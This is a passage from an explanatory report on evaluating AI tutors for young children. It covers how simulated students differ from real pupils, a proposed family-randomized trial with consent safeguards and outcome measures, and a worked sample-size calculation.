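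Simulated pupils also talk differently from real ones. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared them with real middle-school pupils in maths chats on Eedi. Real pupils wrote about four words at a time, while one prompted model wrote nearly eleven. When a tutor asked whether a pupil was happy to enter an answer, the real pupil wrote "yes", while a model thanked the tutor and named its choice. Prompted models asked for information too often and gave too many right answers. When a real pupil had made a mistake, these models made the same one no more than about 3% of the time, unless they had a summary of what the pupil went on to do. Models trained on real chats sounded more like pupils but still rarely reproduced their mistakes.

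*StudentSim* (2026) describes earlier research in which teachers found simulated students too attentive and emotionally flat. Testing with a child who never gets bored misses the main drawback of asking questions first, which is that a real child may leave before hearing the explanation. Suppose a child has a one-in-five chance of leaving each time the assistant asks something instead of explaining. Then 80% of children would still be there after one question, but only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% after five. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the true one would have to be measured with real children. Developers can simulate this loss of interest by ending some conversations at random and by giving the simulated child short replies taken, with permission, from real chats.

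### A trial with real children

Even for ordinary tutoring, few studies have measured what people learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring. Seventy-seven evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only ten measured whether people learned anything, and one tested whether they could still use what they had learned later or apply it to something new.

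The comparison proposed earlier for studying curiosity could also test the draft rule. It compares an assistant that answers directly, one that asks for a guess first, and no assistant. Both assistants should give the same explanations to children aged six to nine. The researchers would randomly assign whole families, so that siblings get the same assistant, and let the children use it for two months. Hints for practice tasks need a separate trial because they should be compared with giving solutions.

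Parents would have to consent, and the children would have to agree too, after hearing in simple words what would happen. Any child could stop at any time without giving a reason. An ethics committee should review the plan, and the researchers should keep only the recordings they need. Both assistants must answer questions about safety or distress immediately. Each gives the explanation within two messages, so the research doesn't deprive any child of one.

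Three outcomes would cover most of what parents worry about:

- **Later questions.** On set days, parents note every "how" or "why" question the child asks anyone. Counting messages to the assistant would be misleading, because asking for a guess produces extra messages by itself.
- **Free exploration.** Each child plays with an unfamiliar toy with several hidden functions, with no assistant in the room. Observers who don't know the child's group count what the child tries and finds.
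- **A delayed test.** A week after the assistant has explained something, the child explains it to an adult. To make the test comparable, the researchers could send every family the same odd objects or pictures, such as a photo of a bottle that has bulged in the freezer, and wait for the child to ask about them.

The researchers should choose one of these as the main outcome in advance. With three independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 14% chance that at least one will look significant when nothing has changed. They should also analyse every child as part of the group they were assigned to, including those who gave up on the assistant. If requests for guesses drive children away, leaving those children out would hide that harm.

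### How many children the trial needs

The number depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For two equal groups, the usual approximation is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here *n* is the number of children in each group and *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from 80% *power*, which means the trial would detect a real effect of size *d* four times out of five.

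| Effect to detect | Calculation | Children per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 SD | 15.68 ÷ 0.0576 = 272.2 | 273 |
| 0.45 SD | 15.68 ÷ 0.2025 = 77.4 | 78 |

The smaller effect, 0.24, is the gain from Socratic tutoring that Asher and colleagues found, and the larger is the loss in Liu and colleagues' first fractions experiment. Both come from studies of adults, and the 0.24 may be an overestimate, as barely significant gains often are. If the true effect on children were 0.12, half as large, the trial would need about 1,090 children in each group.

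If 15% of families drop out, the researchers have to recruit 273 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 322 children per group to finish with 273. Siblings tend to resemble each other, so a trial that includes several children from one family also needs more children in total. Assigning whole school classes to groups would raise the number much further.

A trial could find no difference between the groups and still be too small to rule one out. With 273 children in each group and identical average scores, the 95% interval would run from about −0.17 to +0.17 SD, which would rule out a loss as large as 0.24 SD. With 78 in each group, it would run from about −0.31 to +0.31 SD, so the researchers could not justify telling parents that answering first does no harm.
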